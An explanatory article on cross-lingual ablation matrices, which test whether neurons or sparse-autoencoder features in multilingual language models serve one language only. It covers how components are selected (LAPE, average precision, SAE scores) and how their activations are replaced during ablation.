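# Cross-lingual ablation matrices: testing whether parts of a language model are specific to one language

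## What a cross-lingual ablation matrix is

A cross-lingual ablation matrix is a table of measurements on a multilingual language model. Researchers first assign some of the model's internal parts, such as neurons, to each language. They then disable one language's parts at a time and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text in every language. Each row represents the language whose parts they disabled, and each column represents the language of the test text. Researchers use the matrix to test the claim that these models contain parts that serve only one language, such as French. If the claim is true, the large values should be on the diagonal, where the two languages are the same.

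### The model and its components

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and the splits often look arbitrary. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "Harvard", which is one token when it follows a space and otherwise splits into two, "Har" and "vard".

The mix of languages in training data varies a good deal between multilingual models. The data for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, was fairly balanced. Meta's LLaMA-2 was trained mostly on English. Multilingual text made up about 3% of the data for its successor, Llama 3, a figure that Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) cite in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

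Nearly all of these models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one design. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The feed-forward block takes a vector $\tilde{h}$ of $d$ numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix:

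$$h = \mathrm{act}(\tilde{h}W_1)\,W_2$$

A neuron is one unit of the hidden layer between the two matrices, consisting of a single column of $W_1$ with the nonlinear function applied to its output. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the cross-lingual ablation matrix, uses this definition. In the basic design, a layer has $4d$ neurons. Newer models multiply the hidden values by an additional projection of the input before $W_2$, but the definition of a neuron stays the same. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has about 352,000 neurons, and the 70-billion version has about 2.29 million. A neuron's activation is its output on a given token, and the neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero.

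Single neurons can be hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues found many in the early layers that respond to a jumble of unrelated word sequences, which is what one would expect if a model has more things to represent than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to untangle the jumble. It is a second network, trained separately, that takes a vector $x$ of $N$ activations from one layer of the model and rebuilds it out of $M$ learned directions, with $M$ much larger than $N$:

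$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training keeps the copy $\hat{x}$ close to the original $x$ while holding almost all entries of $f$ at zero, so only a few directions contribute at a time. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is one such direction, called a feature. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) puts the usual number of active features in the hundreds, out of a total of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Researchers hope that each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as Korean text, and check this by reading the inputs that activate it most.

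Neurons and SAE features are both components, meaning parts of a model that one can disable alone.

### Loss, perplexity and ablation

To score a model on a text of $T$ tokens, researchers take the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms with the sign reversed. The result is the loss $L$. Its exponential is the perplexity:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad \mathrm{PPL} = e^{L}$$

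A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a loss of about 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens each time. Higher values are worse for both. Adding 0.69 to the loss doubles the perplexity.

Raw perplexity scores are hard to compare across languages. In *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the intact 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 had a perplexity of 3.8 on Greek, 13.5 on French and 92 on Swahili. Greek probably scores lower than French because the model splits Greek into very short tokens, each easy to guess from the one before, and not because the model is better at Greek. Any comparison between languages therefore has to measure each one against its own baseline.

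Ablation means disabling a component while the model runs. The simplest way is to set its activation to zero, and another is to hold it at an average value. An SAE feature is a direction in activation space rather than a single unit, so Deng and colleagues ablate it by subtracting the part of the activation vector that lies along that direction. The model isn't retrained, so the remaining components can't learn to compensate.

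### Rows, columns and entries

Write $S_i$ for the set of components that researchers have assigned to language $i$, and $L_j$ for the loss on text in language $j$. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

$$M(i,j) = L_j(\text{model without } S_i) - L_j(\text{intact model})$$

Each row of the matrix is the language whose components are disabled, and each column is the language of the test text. Tang and colleagues set this convention, and later work such as *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) follows it. Both of those papers fill the cells with changes in perplexity, while *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses changes in loss, as in the formula above. A change in loss of $M(i,j)$ means that the ablation multiplies the perplexity by $e^{M(i,j)}$. The matrix need not be symmetric, since the entry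 for French components and Spanish text comes from a different ablation than the entry for Spanish components and French text. A matrix for seven languages takes 56 measurements, because the intact model and each of its seven ablated versions are tested on all seven texts.

Suppose researchers have picked 500 neurons each for French, Hindi and English and obtained this matrix (the figures are invented):

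| Neurons disabled | French text | Hindi text | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Hindi | 1.90 | 2.10 | 1.80 |
| English | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The French row shows what people mean when they call a set of neurons specific. If the intact model had a loss of 2.10 on the French text, the damaged model has a loss of 3.30, and its perplexity rises from about 8 to 27. On Hindi and English, perplexity rises by 3% and 6%, which a user would probably not notice.

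Disabling the Hindi neurons badly damages the model's performance in every language. The damage is greatest in Hindi, so the diagonal entry is still the largest in its row, but perplexity on English also rises sixfold, and French is damaged more than when its own neurons are disabled. The Hindi neurons evidently do something the model needs for text in general. In an extreme real case, *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) set to zero the 3% of LLaMA-2's weights that mattered most across six languages (individual weights rather than whole neurons). Perplexity rose above 40,000 on all 11 languages in the main table, and on Arabic it went from 6.8 to more than 127,000 in the smaller model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found the same kind of collapse after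 removing weights important to all three of its languages, and more selective damage after removing weights important to one.

The English row is close to zero. The −0.01 means that the model predicted Hindi slightly better without the English neurons. Such a small negative value is not a concern; *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) has several in its 15-language matrix. A row of values near zero may mean that the disabled components contribute little to predictions in any language. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 3% of weights that mattered least, perplexity on Arabic rose from 6.771 to 6.772.

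A flat English row may reflect which components were ablated, so it doesn't show that the model has no components devoted to English. English rows do come out flat in practice. *LangFIR* (2026) reports almost no change in loss after ablating English SAE features in most layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and suggests that information about English is spread thinly over many features. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* points instead to how the neurons are chosen. In the same model, ablating English neurons chosen by how often they fire did no measurable damage, but ablating a set chosen by comparing the whole range of activations across languages raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47 nats.

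### Why firing is not enough

A neuron can fire on French text, and seldom on anything else, without the model depending on it for French. Ablation tests for that dependence. Scores such as LAPE (language activation probability entropy) instead rank all the neurons in a model by how selectively they fire on one language. This is the obvious way to look for French neurons, and it takes much less computation than ablation.

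The same worry came up earlier with image classifiers. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for one class of image poorly predicts how much the network's performance drops when the unit is removed. In one set of networks, the correlation was −0.43. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that selectivity does predict the damage reasonably well if one measures accuracy on the particular class instead of overall accuracy. An ablation matrix likewise records the damage to each language separately, since an average over all of them would hide it.

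Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons in language models that fire on French. Ablating one such neuron, by setting it to zero, raised the loss on French text by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and more than forty times as many neurons. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) tracked neurons that detect German through the training of the smaller model. At some point in training, 229 neurons could tell German from English with good accuracy, but ablating most of them one by one had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Ablating one of them at the end of training raised the loss on German by over 10%. Early in training, that neuron already detected German well, but ablating it raised the loss by only 0.4%, so the model came to rely on it later.

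These tests covered single neurons, mostly in small models. In February 2024, Tang and colleagues tested whole sets of neurons. They drew an analogy to the regions of the human brain that support particular language functions, such as Broca's area. They chose a set of neurons for each of seven languages in LLaMA-2 (six in BLOOM), switched off one set at a time, and recorded the model's perplexity on every language. The resulting grid of perplexities is the cross-lingual ablation matrix. Deng and colleagues later applied the comparison between the target language and the others to SAE features.

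A component may also turn out to be needed for a language where nobody expected it to matter. "Activation does not imply functional necessity", Le and Li (2026) write in *CRANE*. They disabled neurons in LLaMA-2 7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Disabling the neurons that LAPE had picked for Vietnamese barely changed Vietnamese accuracy (0.37 before, 0.38 after). Le and Li's own method traces each prediction back to the neurons that contributed to it. Disabling the neurons it picked for Vietnamese lowered Vietnamese accuracy to 0.22, but it also lowered English accuracy from 0.46 to 0.35. Le and Li call such neurons "language-selective but non-exclusive". I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers.

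The Vietnamese test offers four answers per question, so guessing scores 0.25. The intact model scores 0.37, only 0.12 above that, which leaves little room for an ablation to lower the score. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) notes that the work covers one model family and three languages.

### Three meanings of "language-specific"

Papers use "language-specific" for at least three different claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

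The weakest claim is that a component is active only for one language. We can establish this without ablation, by running text through the model and recording when the component is active. Most of the 229 German detectors that Quirke and colleagues found would have fit this description at some stage of training.

An ablation matrix tests the stronger claim that the model needs the component for one language but not for the others. This can be true even if the component is active for every language. For example, a neuron might fire on every language but produce distinctly higher values on Japanese, and the model could depend on that difference. Counting how often the neuron fires would not reveal this difference.

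The most ambitious claim is that the component encodes the language itself. Hindi text differs from English text in vocabulary and grammar, but it also uses different letters, and a Hindi encyclopedia has more articles about Indian politics and cricket. A component could respond to any of these differences. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that their French neuron also fires on French names in text that is not French, and they ask "what *is* French?" Models seem to represent topics and language partly separately. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, neurons tied to a culture but not to a language accounted for about 76% of the damage from disabling all the culture neurons. The component may also be responding to script. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) found that Hindi in Latin letters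 activates largely different components from Hindi in its own script.

However, some evidence suggests that these features respond to more than the letters of the current token. Deng and colleagues put Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences and found that the model's Spanish features were more active on those nouns than when the nouns stood alone. The nouns were still in Korean letters, so the features must have picked up something from the rest of the sentence. This does not show that the features encode Spanish as such.

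A matrix cannot by itself establish that a set of neurons is specific to one language, because the result depends on which languages have a column. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing neurons is relative to the languages present, and so is the pattern of damage. In the invented example, Hindi is the only language written in Devanagari. Ablating neurons that process Devanagari letters, but nothing else particular to Hindi, could therefore damage performance only in Hindi, and their row would look as specific as the French one. Marathi uses the same script, so the damage should also appear in a Marathi column if one were added.

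## Choosing the components to test

Researchers must choose the sets $S_i$ before they can fill in a matrix. Testing LLaMA-2 70B on seven languages after removing each of its neurons in turn would take about 16 million runs, so researchers rank components by a score that takes less compute and ablate only the top-ranked ones. The score nearly always depends on how the components activate on text in different languages, although a few methods, such as Le and Li's CRANE, use a neuron's contribution to the output. The choice of score affects the matrix. For example, selecting only components that are active in a single language makes large off-diagonal entries less likely.

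### LAPE

Tang and colleagues compute LAPE from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. For each neuron $n$ and language $k$, they count the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation $a_n$ is above zero. This is its activation probability, or firing rate:

$$p_n^k = P(a_n > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

They divide the neuron's firing rates by their sum, so that the results add up to one, and take the entropy:

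$$q_n^k = \frac{p_n^k}{\sum_j p_n^j}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_n = -\sum_k q_n^k \ln q_n^k$$

The entropy is zero if the neuron fires in only one language. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, if the neuron fires equally often in all of them.

A neuron might fire on 60% of French tokens, 5% of Hindi tokens, 5% of English tokens and 10% of Spanish tokens. The rates add up to 0.80, so the shares are 0.75, 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.125. The four terms of the entropy are 0.216, 0.173, 0.173 and 0.260, which add up to 0.82 nats. The maximum for four languages is 1.39 nats.

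Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, subject to a minimum firing rate. The minimum is necessary because dividing by the sum removes how active a neuron is overall. A neuron with rates a hundred times smaller than those in the example would also score 0.82, although it hardly ever fires. The minimum is the 95th percentile of firing rates across all neurons and languages. In LLaMA-2 70B this is 0.515, so a neuron has to fire on more than half the tokens of at least one language.

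The threshold also decides which languages a neuron belongs to. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a neuron belongs to every language in which its rate is above the threshold. (That paper keeps the lowest 5% instead of the lowest 1%.) The table applies a threshold of 0.515 to four invented neurons.

| Neuron | French | Hindi | English | Spanish | Entropy | Assigned to |
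|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.82 | French |
| B | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.78 | French and Spanish |
| C | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.79 | French |
| D | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.82 | none |

Neuron B fires as often on Spanish as on French, yet it has lower entropy than neuron A and so ranks as more specific. LAPE ranks neurons as more specific when they are silent in most languages, which can easily be true of a neuron that two languages share. Because neuron B is in both sets, ablating the French neurons also removes part of the Spanish set. If the model relies on neuron B for Spanish, the damage will appear off the diagonal, in the French row and the Spanish column.

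A neuron is often in more than one language's set. The sets that Tang and colleagues report for LLaMA-2 70B have 34,527 members in total but contain only about 23,000 distinct neurons, so each of these neurons is in 1.5 sets on average. Roughly a quarter of the neurons they found for Chinese and Japanese are in both sets.

Neuron C causes a similar problem that is harder to notice. It fires on 40% of Spanish tokens, but this is below the threshold, so LAPE counts it as purely French. A matrix built from neurons chosen by LAPE could therefore easily show off-diagonal effects, which makes a clean diagonal stronger evidence that the neurons are language-specific.

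The high threshold also excludes specialised neurons that fire rarely, even if they are exclusive to one language. A neuron that fires only on one French verb ending would not pass, because no ending occurs on half of all tokens. A LAPE matrix therefore describes only neurons that are active through most of a text.

LAPE also selects a different number of neurons for each language. In LLaMA-2 70B, it selects 6,154 for Spanish and only 836 for English. Tang and colleagues suggest that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the training data. The English row of the matrix therefore shows the effect of an ablation about seven times smaller than the Spanish one, which may explain some of the difference between the rows. The number of neurons also varies between selection rules. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports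 damage per neuron alongside the raw damage because, in Llama 3.1 8B, LAPE picked 4,587 neurons and the paper's own rule picked 2,972.

### Other ways to score a neuron across languages

Tang and colleagues compared LAPE with a variant, LAVE (language activation value entropy), which uses a neuron's mean activation in each language instead of its firing rate but is otherwise the same. Unlike LAPE, LAVE can identify a neuron that fires equally often on every language but more strongly on one.

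However, a few extreme values can make a mean high. A neuron with an activation of 10 on 2% of tokens and zero on the rest has the same mean as one with an activation of 0.4 on half of them and zero on the rest. Ablating the first would directly affect few predictions. Means can also be negative in modern models, and the entropy formula doesn't work for negative shares. In the matrix for LLaMA-2 7B, LAVE produced more damage across languages than LAPE did.

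Another method in the same comparison, parameter variation, uses changes in weights instead of activations. Tang and colleagues trained a separate copy of the model on instructions in each language, with 52,000 examples per language and two passes over the data. They then measured how far each weight in the attention and feed-forward blocks had changed from its original value, and looked for weights that had changed little in one or two languages and a lot in the others. To reuse the entropy formula, they measured each change relative to the largest one, so a small change counted as a large share.

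The reasoning is presumably that training changes a weight little if it already suits the language. But the amount of change also depends on the instruction data and the training settings, which have little to do with how the original model processes French. The method also selects individual weights, some of them in attention blocks, whereas LAPE selects whole neurons. A difference between the two matrices could therefore come from either how well each method selects components or the kind of component removed.

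*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* addresses a different weakness of firing rates. The activation function in Llama models can produce small negative values, and LAPE treats all of them as silence. A neuron could take clearly different negative values on English than on other languages and still have a firing rate of zero everywhere. The paper instead compares the full distributions of activation values. If $f_n^k(v)$ is the density of neuron $n$'s activation values in language $k$, the overlap between languages $k$ and $j$ is

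$$O_n(k,j) = \int \min\big(f_n^k(v),\, f_n^j(v)\big)\,dv$$

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if no value occurs in both. For each neuron, the method divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between a language in one group and a language in the other is as small as possible. It keeps the neurons for which this overlap is lowest, using the lowest 1% in the main experiments. It then assigns each of these neurons to the languages in its smaller group.

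A neuron can again belong to several languages, but here each combination of languages has its own set. A neuron for Chinese and Japanese goes into a Chinese–Japanese set, separate from the set for Chinese alone. This mattered a great deal in Llama 3.1 8B, where 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with at least one other language and 58% belonged to the Chinese–Japanese set. A researcher who kept only single-language neurons would have had very few for Chinese, and might then have taken a weak Chinese row as evidence that the model does no special processing of Chinese.

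The same paper also describes a 2026 revision of LAPE by another group, also led by a Zhang. The revised score subtracts a multiple of the neuron's highest firing rate from the entropy:

$$\text{score}_n = \mathrm{LAPE}_n - \lambda \max_k p_n^k$$

A low score is still best, so the extra term favours neurons that fire often in at least one language. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term, and its value differs between models. Neurons that exceed an activity threshold in more than one language go into a separate category.

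### Treating each neuron as a language detector

*On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method for finding neurons that respond to particular words, using it to measure how well a neuron's activation separates one language from all the others.

For French, they use 500 French texts and 2,500 texts in five other languages. They average the neuron's activation over the tokens of each text, then rank all 3,000 texts from the highest average to the lowest. If $r_k$ is the rank of the $k$-th French text from the top, the average precision is

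$$AP = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

Each term is the proportion of French texts among all texts ranked at or above the $k$-th French text. The average precision is 1 if the French texts fill the first 500 places, about 0.17 if the order is random, and about 0.09 if they fill the last 500 places.

Kojima and colleagues take the 1,000 neurons with the highest average precision and the 1,000 with the lowest. They include the lowest because a neuron that is consistently less active on French than on any other language also distinguishes French. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) simplifies this by using the correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activation the language label explains, so neurons with unusually high or unusually low activation on a language both get a high score.

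Neurons with low activation on the target language can make an ablation matrix misleading. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on every language except French, where it is 0. Its activation perfectly distinguishes French from the other languages, so it would qualify as a French neuron. But setting it to zero changes nothing on French text and may damage every other language. The French row would then have large values everywhere except on the diagonal. This didn't affect Kojima and colleagues' steering experiments, because they set the neurons to their median value on the target language to make the model write in it. Anyone who reuses their selection for a matrix should check which of the 2,000 neurons cause the damage.

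Selecting a fixed number of neurons has an advantage over LAPE because every row of the matrix removes the same number. The disadvantage is that every language gets 2,000 neurons, even if fewer are useful for identifying it.

Kojima and colleagues found that any two languages shared less than 5% of their neurons. This is weak evidence that models keep languages apart, because the selection rule makes a low figure likely. If a neuron is equally active on French and Spanish, ranking texts by its activation won't put French above Spanish. Its average precision for either language is therefore about 0.5, and neurons active on just one of the two will score higher. In XGLM-564M, one of the smaller models they tested, French shared more neurons with Chinese (93) than with Spanish (57), which is hard to explain by similarity between the languages. The numbers also aren't directly comparable with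 those for LAPE. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, almost four times as many as Tang and colleagues, so they must include units outside the hidden layer of the feed-forward block.

### Choosing SAE features

Deng and colleagues score a feature by how much more active it is on one language than on the others. Let $\mu_s^k$ be the mean activation of feature $s$ on text in language $k$, and let $K$ be the number of languages. The score for language $i$ is

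$$\nu_s^i = \mu_s^i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k \neq i}\mu_s^k$$

They compute this for ten languages and rank the features in each layer separately. For each language, they then ablate the top two features in a layer. The top-ranked feature usually scores far above the rest.

Averaging over the other languages can hide the fact that two languages share a feature. Suppose one feature has a mean activation of 8 on Spanish, 5 on Portuguese and 0 on the other eight languages. Its score for Spanish is 8 − 5/9, or about 7.4. A second feature, with a mean of 7 on Spanish and 0 on every other language, scores 7.0 and ranks lower, although it is more specific to Spanish. Something similar happened in Gemma 2 2B, one of Google's open models, where the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features in six layers. Deng and colleagues use this overlap to explain why ablating French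 features raised the loss on Spanish in some layers.

The score also favours features with large activations, because it is a difference rather than a ratio. Removing a strongly active feature changes the model's internal state more, so this rule should produce larger diagonal entries than one based on how often a feature is active.

SAE-LAPE, the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, does count how often each feature is active. It uses the same entropy formula as LAPE but replaces the activity threshold. SAE features are silent most of the time, and the 95th percentile of their activation rates is 0.0007, so the original threshold would exclude almost nothing. SAE-LAPE applies these rules:

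- In at least one language, the feature must be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples.
- The feature belongs to every language in which its rate is at least half its highest rate.
- Only features that belong to exactly one language remain.

If the neurons in the table above were SAE features, A would pass the half-rate rule, since its next-highest rate (0.10) is far below half of 0.60. The rule would exclude B and C as shared between French and Spanish, although LAPE would have kept them.

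In Llama 3.2 1B, the rules select 540 of about two million features, across 15 languages. SAE-LAPE excludes another 503 because they are active in several languages. The matrix therefore omits nearly half the candidates, and these are the ones most likely to cause damage off the diagonal when ablated. Damage confined to the diagonal is still informative, since selective activity doesn't guarantee damage, but it describes only the selected features. It is little evidence of how separately the model processes languages as a whole. LAPE's more permissive rule gives a harder test.

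The half-rate rule can pass features whose activity is spread across several languages. A feature active on 60% of French tokens and 29% of tokens in each of three other languages would pass, although its entropy would be 1.33 nats, close to the maximum of 1.39. Counting how often a feature is active also ignores how strongly it responds. One of the features that SAE-LAPE assigned to Japanese is strongly active on parts of Bulgarian words, and one assigned to Turkish also responds to verb endings in Romance languages. Deng and colleagues' score would account for the strength of those responses.

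The requirement that a feature be active on at least 10% of tokens may exclude English features in particular. The paper suggests that English dominates the training data of both the model and the SAE, so the SAE splits English among many narrow features, each active too rarely to qualify. The English row would then contain only the broad features that remained.

### The languages in the comparison

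These scores all compare languages from a chosen list, using activations or, for parameter variation, the changes from training on each language. A component that looks specific to one language may therefore look shared once a related language is added. Tang and colleagues' seven languages include Indonesian but not Malay, which is very similar. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) applies the same LAPE thresholds to 18 languages, including both. A neuron that fires on both Indonesian and Malay could be classified as specific to Indonesian with the first list, but would be assigned to both languages with the second.

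A longer list of languages also makes each language's set of neurons smaller, and its ablation weaker, unless the languages share more neurons. This is because LAPE always keeps 1% of the neurons, and with 18 languages it has to divide them among more than twice as many sets. The 95th percentile changes too, because it is calculated from the firing rates for all the languages together. Two papers with different language lists can therefore ablate quite different French neurons, even if they use the same model and the same LAPE settings.

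An absolute rule can select neurons without comparing languages. As a baseline, Rahmanisa and colleagues also select every neuron whose activation is above zero on every sentence in a language. This produces large sets that overlap heavily, since a neuron that responds to every kind of text would qualify for all 18 languages. Researchers compare languages to exclude such neurons.

*LangFIR* uses random tokens in place of text from other languages. For each target language, it takes around 100 sentences and an equal number of random sequences drawn from the model's vocabulary. It keeps the SAE features that are active in all the sentences, then removes those that are also active in all the random sequences. The second step removes features for things such as punctuation and white space, and these features make up nearly all the candidates. Fewer than five features per language typically remain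 in Llama 3.1 8B.

LangFIR never examines a second language, so its choice of French features doesn't change when Spanish is added to the study, and it has no step that excludes features active on both. If ablating its features still damages only one column of the matrix, that result didn't come from discarding shared features during selection. This makes LangFIR a useful check on methods like SAE-LAPE, although a feature for a script could pass its random-token filter as easily as a feature for a language.

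### Separate text for selection and testing

Researchers should choose components on one sample of text and measure the damage from ablating them on another. Any ranking of hundreds of thousands of components will put some near the top because of peculiarities of the sample. If the French sample contains many articles about cycling, a neuron that responds to cycling may be mistaken for a French neuron. Ablating it would raise the loss on that sample more than on text in other languages, but much of the damage would disappear on French text with fewer articles about cycling.

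The risk depends partly on sample size. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens per language, so chance has almost no effect on their firing rates. Deng and colleagues chose their features using 100 sentences per language, probably a few thousand tokens. Small samples can still be enough for the strongest features, since LangFIR's selection hardly changed once the sample reached about 100 sentences. Weaker features near a cut-off are more likely to have been selected by chance.

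Most of the papers do separate the two samples in some way. Tang and colleagues test on a million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, all from after September 2022 to keep the test text out of the models' training data. Rahmanisa and colleagues select neurons on the development part of FLORES-200, a collection of sentences translated into about 200 languages, and measure perplexity on its test part. SAE-LAPE uses training data from three collections to choose features and the test part of FLORES+, a later version of FLORES-200, to measure the damage. Deng and colleagues describe a separate set of 500 sentences, but only in connection with steering vectors, so it is unclear whether they also used it for the ablations.

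A new sample from the same source removes accidents of sampling but not lasting differences in content, such as Hindi Wikipedia's greater coverage of Indian politics. A neuron for Indian politics could be mistaken for a Hindi neuron in the first sample, and ablating it could then damage performance on Hindi in the second. This is a real risk, since SAE-LAPE's features include a Thai feature for the word "Thailand", a Portuguese one for "Brazil" and a Hindi one for "Pakistan".

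Translated collections such as FLORES largely solve this problem because they contain the same sentences, and therefore the same topics, in every language. However, they have fewer sentences, and translated text may differ from what people write in the language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* selects neurons using 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia per language, then tests them on other Wikipedia text and on FLORES+. If an effect appears only on Wikipedia, the neurons may have responded to its topics.

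If researchers try several thresholds and report the one that gives the clearest diagonal, they are using the test text to select components. They can avoid this by tuning the thresholds on a third sample. LangFIR uses three separate sets for its steering experiments, one to construct the steering vectors, one to tune the settings and one for the final evaluation. Rahmanisa and colleagues avoid tuning LAPE by taking both of its thresholds unchanged from Tang and colleagues, but a threshold that suits seven languages in LLaMA-2 may not suit 18 languages in a different model.

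## Disabling the components and running controls

After choosing the sets $S_i$, researchers have to decide what a disabled component should output. A neuron always passes some number on to the rest of the model, so disabling it means replacing its activation with another value. This value affects how large the matrix entries are, and sometimes which cells have the large ones.

### Replacing a neuron's activation

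Let $a_n(t)$ be the activation of neuron $n$ on token $t$. Tang and colleagues set it to zero on every token, for all the neurons in a set at once:

$$a_n(t) \to 0$$

LLaMA-2 multiplies each activation by a second number before passing it on, so setting an activation to zero removes the neuron's whole contribution. This method relies on a zero carrying no information, which is not true of every neuron. If a neuron normally stays at 0.8 and drops to zero at the end of a sentence, zeroing it would mark every token as the end of a sentence.

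Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over some reference text $R$:

$$a_n(t) \to \mu_n^R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{u \in R} a_n(u)$$

This assumes that the average is a neutral value, but that depends on the reference text. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across that text and preserves whatever is constant. Suppose a neuron stays near 2 throughout French text and near 0 in every other language. If the reference text is all French, mean ablation leaves the neuron near 2, and the model can still use it to identify the text as French. An ablation matrix is meant to test this kind of information, so the reference text should contain all the languages in equal amounts.

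Researchers can also use the neuron's mean on another language $j$:

$$a_n(t) \to \mu_n^j$$

Verma and colleagues tested Hindi and English by replacing a component's value in one language with a value typical of the other. In one case perplexity fell because the model had switched language. The method assumes that the replacement removes the first language's signal, but it may also insert evidence for the wrong language.

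The table shows what these methods do to an invented neuron with a mean activation of 2 on French and 0 on Hindi.

| Replacement value | On French text | On Hindi text |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Mean over both languages | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Mean over the language of the text | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Mean over the other language | 2 → 0 | 0 → 2 |

Zeroing leaves this neuron unchanged on Hindi text, so the off-diagonal entry will be close to zero whatever the model uses the neuron for. Selecting such neurons therefore makes large off-diagonal entries less likely. Replacing the neuron's activation with the mean over both languages does change it on Hindi text, and the loss may rise. But that wouldn't show that the model needs the neuron for Hindi, because an activation of 1 could be misleading evidence of French. For neurons that are normally silent near zero, zeroing comes closer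 to testing whether the model needs them for a given language.

Resampling replaces the activation with the neuron's value on a randomly chosen piece of other text. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), this is probably the most principled option, since every replacement is a value the model produces. Resampling needs many draws to give a stable result. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using the neuron's most common value instead, because activations often cluster around a single peak. For a neuron that is inactive in six languages out of seven, that peak is probably near zero, so using it would hardly differ from zeroing the neuron.

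### Removing an SAE feature

Deng and colleagues remove a feature's direction from the residual stream, the running vector to which each attention and feed-forward block adds its output. If $\hat{d}$ is that direction, scaled to length one, and $x$ is the vector, the subtraction is

$$x \to x - \hat{d}\,(\hat{d}^{\top}x)$$

This is zeroing applied to a direction, and it removes everything along that direction, including what other features contribute. An SAE has far more directions than the vector has dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles to one another. If another feature has an activation of 10 and its direction has a cosine of 0.3 with $\hat{d}$, the projection removes 3 units of that feature's contribution. The projection also changes the vector on tokens where the target feature is inactive. Subtracting only the target feature's own contribution (its activation times its direction)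 would avoid both problems, but would leave behind anything the SAE failed to attribute to the feature.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses a fixed push in place of a projection:

$$x \to x + \alpha\, z_s^{\max} d_s$$

Here $z_s^{\max}$ is the highest activation of feature $s$ in the multilingual text, and $\alpha$ is −0.2 for the main matrix. The push applies to every token and to all of a language's features in all layers at once. Using it assumes that a constant shift is a fair substitute for removal. If a feature's maximum is 10, the method subtracts 2 from its activation on every token. An activation of 8 on a French token falls to 6, and an activation of 0 on a Hindi token falls to −2, which the SAE can never produce.

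The push has an advantage over zeroing because it is equally large in every language. If Hindi predictions remain intact, the reason can't be that the feature was inactive on Hindi text and the ablation changed nothing in the model. The drawback is that the experimenter has to choose $\alpha$ as well as the number of features. The same paper reports larger changes in perplexity as the magnitude of $\alpha$ increases, so entries from matrices that use different values of $\alpha$ are not comparable.

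### Lost information and shock

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can worsen a model's output. It can delete information that the model was using, which is the effect the matrix should measure. It can also "spoof" the rest of the model by inserting new information. The model may then process the text as if it were some other text, or enter a state that never occurred in training. Later layers did not learn to handle such a state, so their output may be poor even if no important information is missing.

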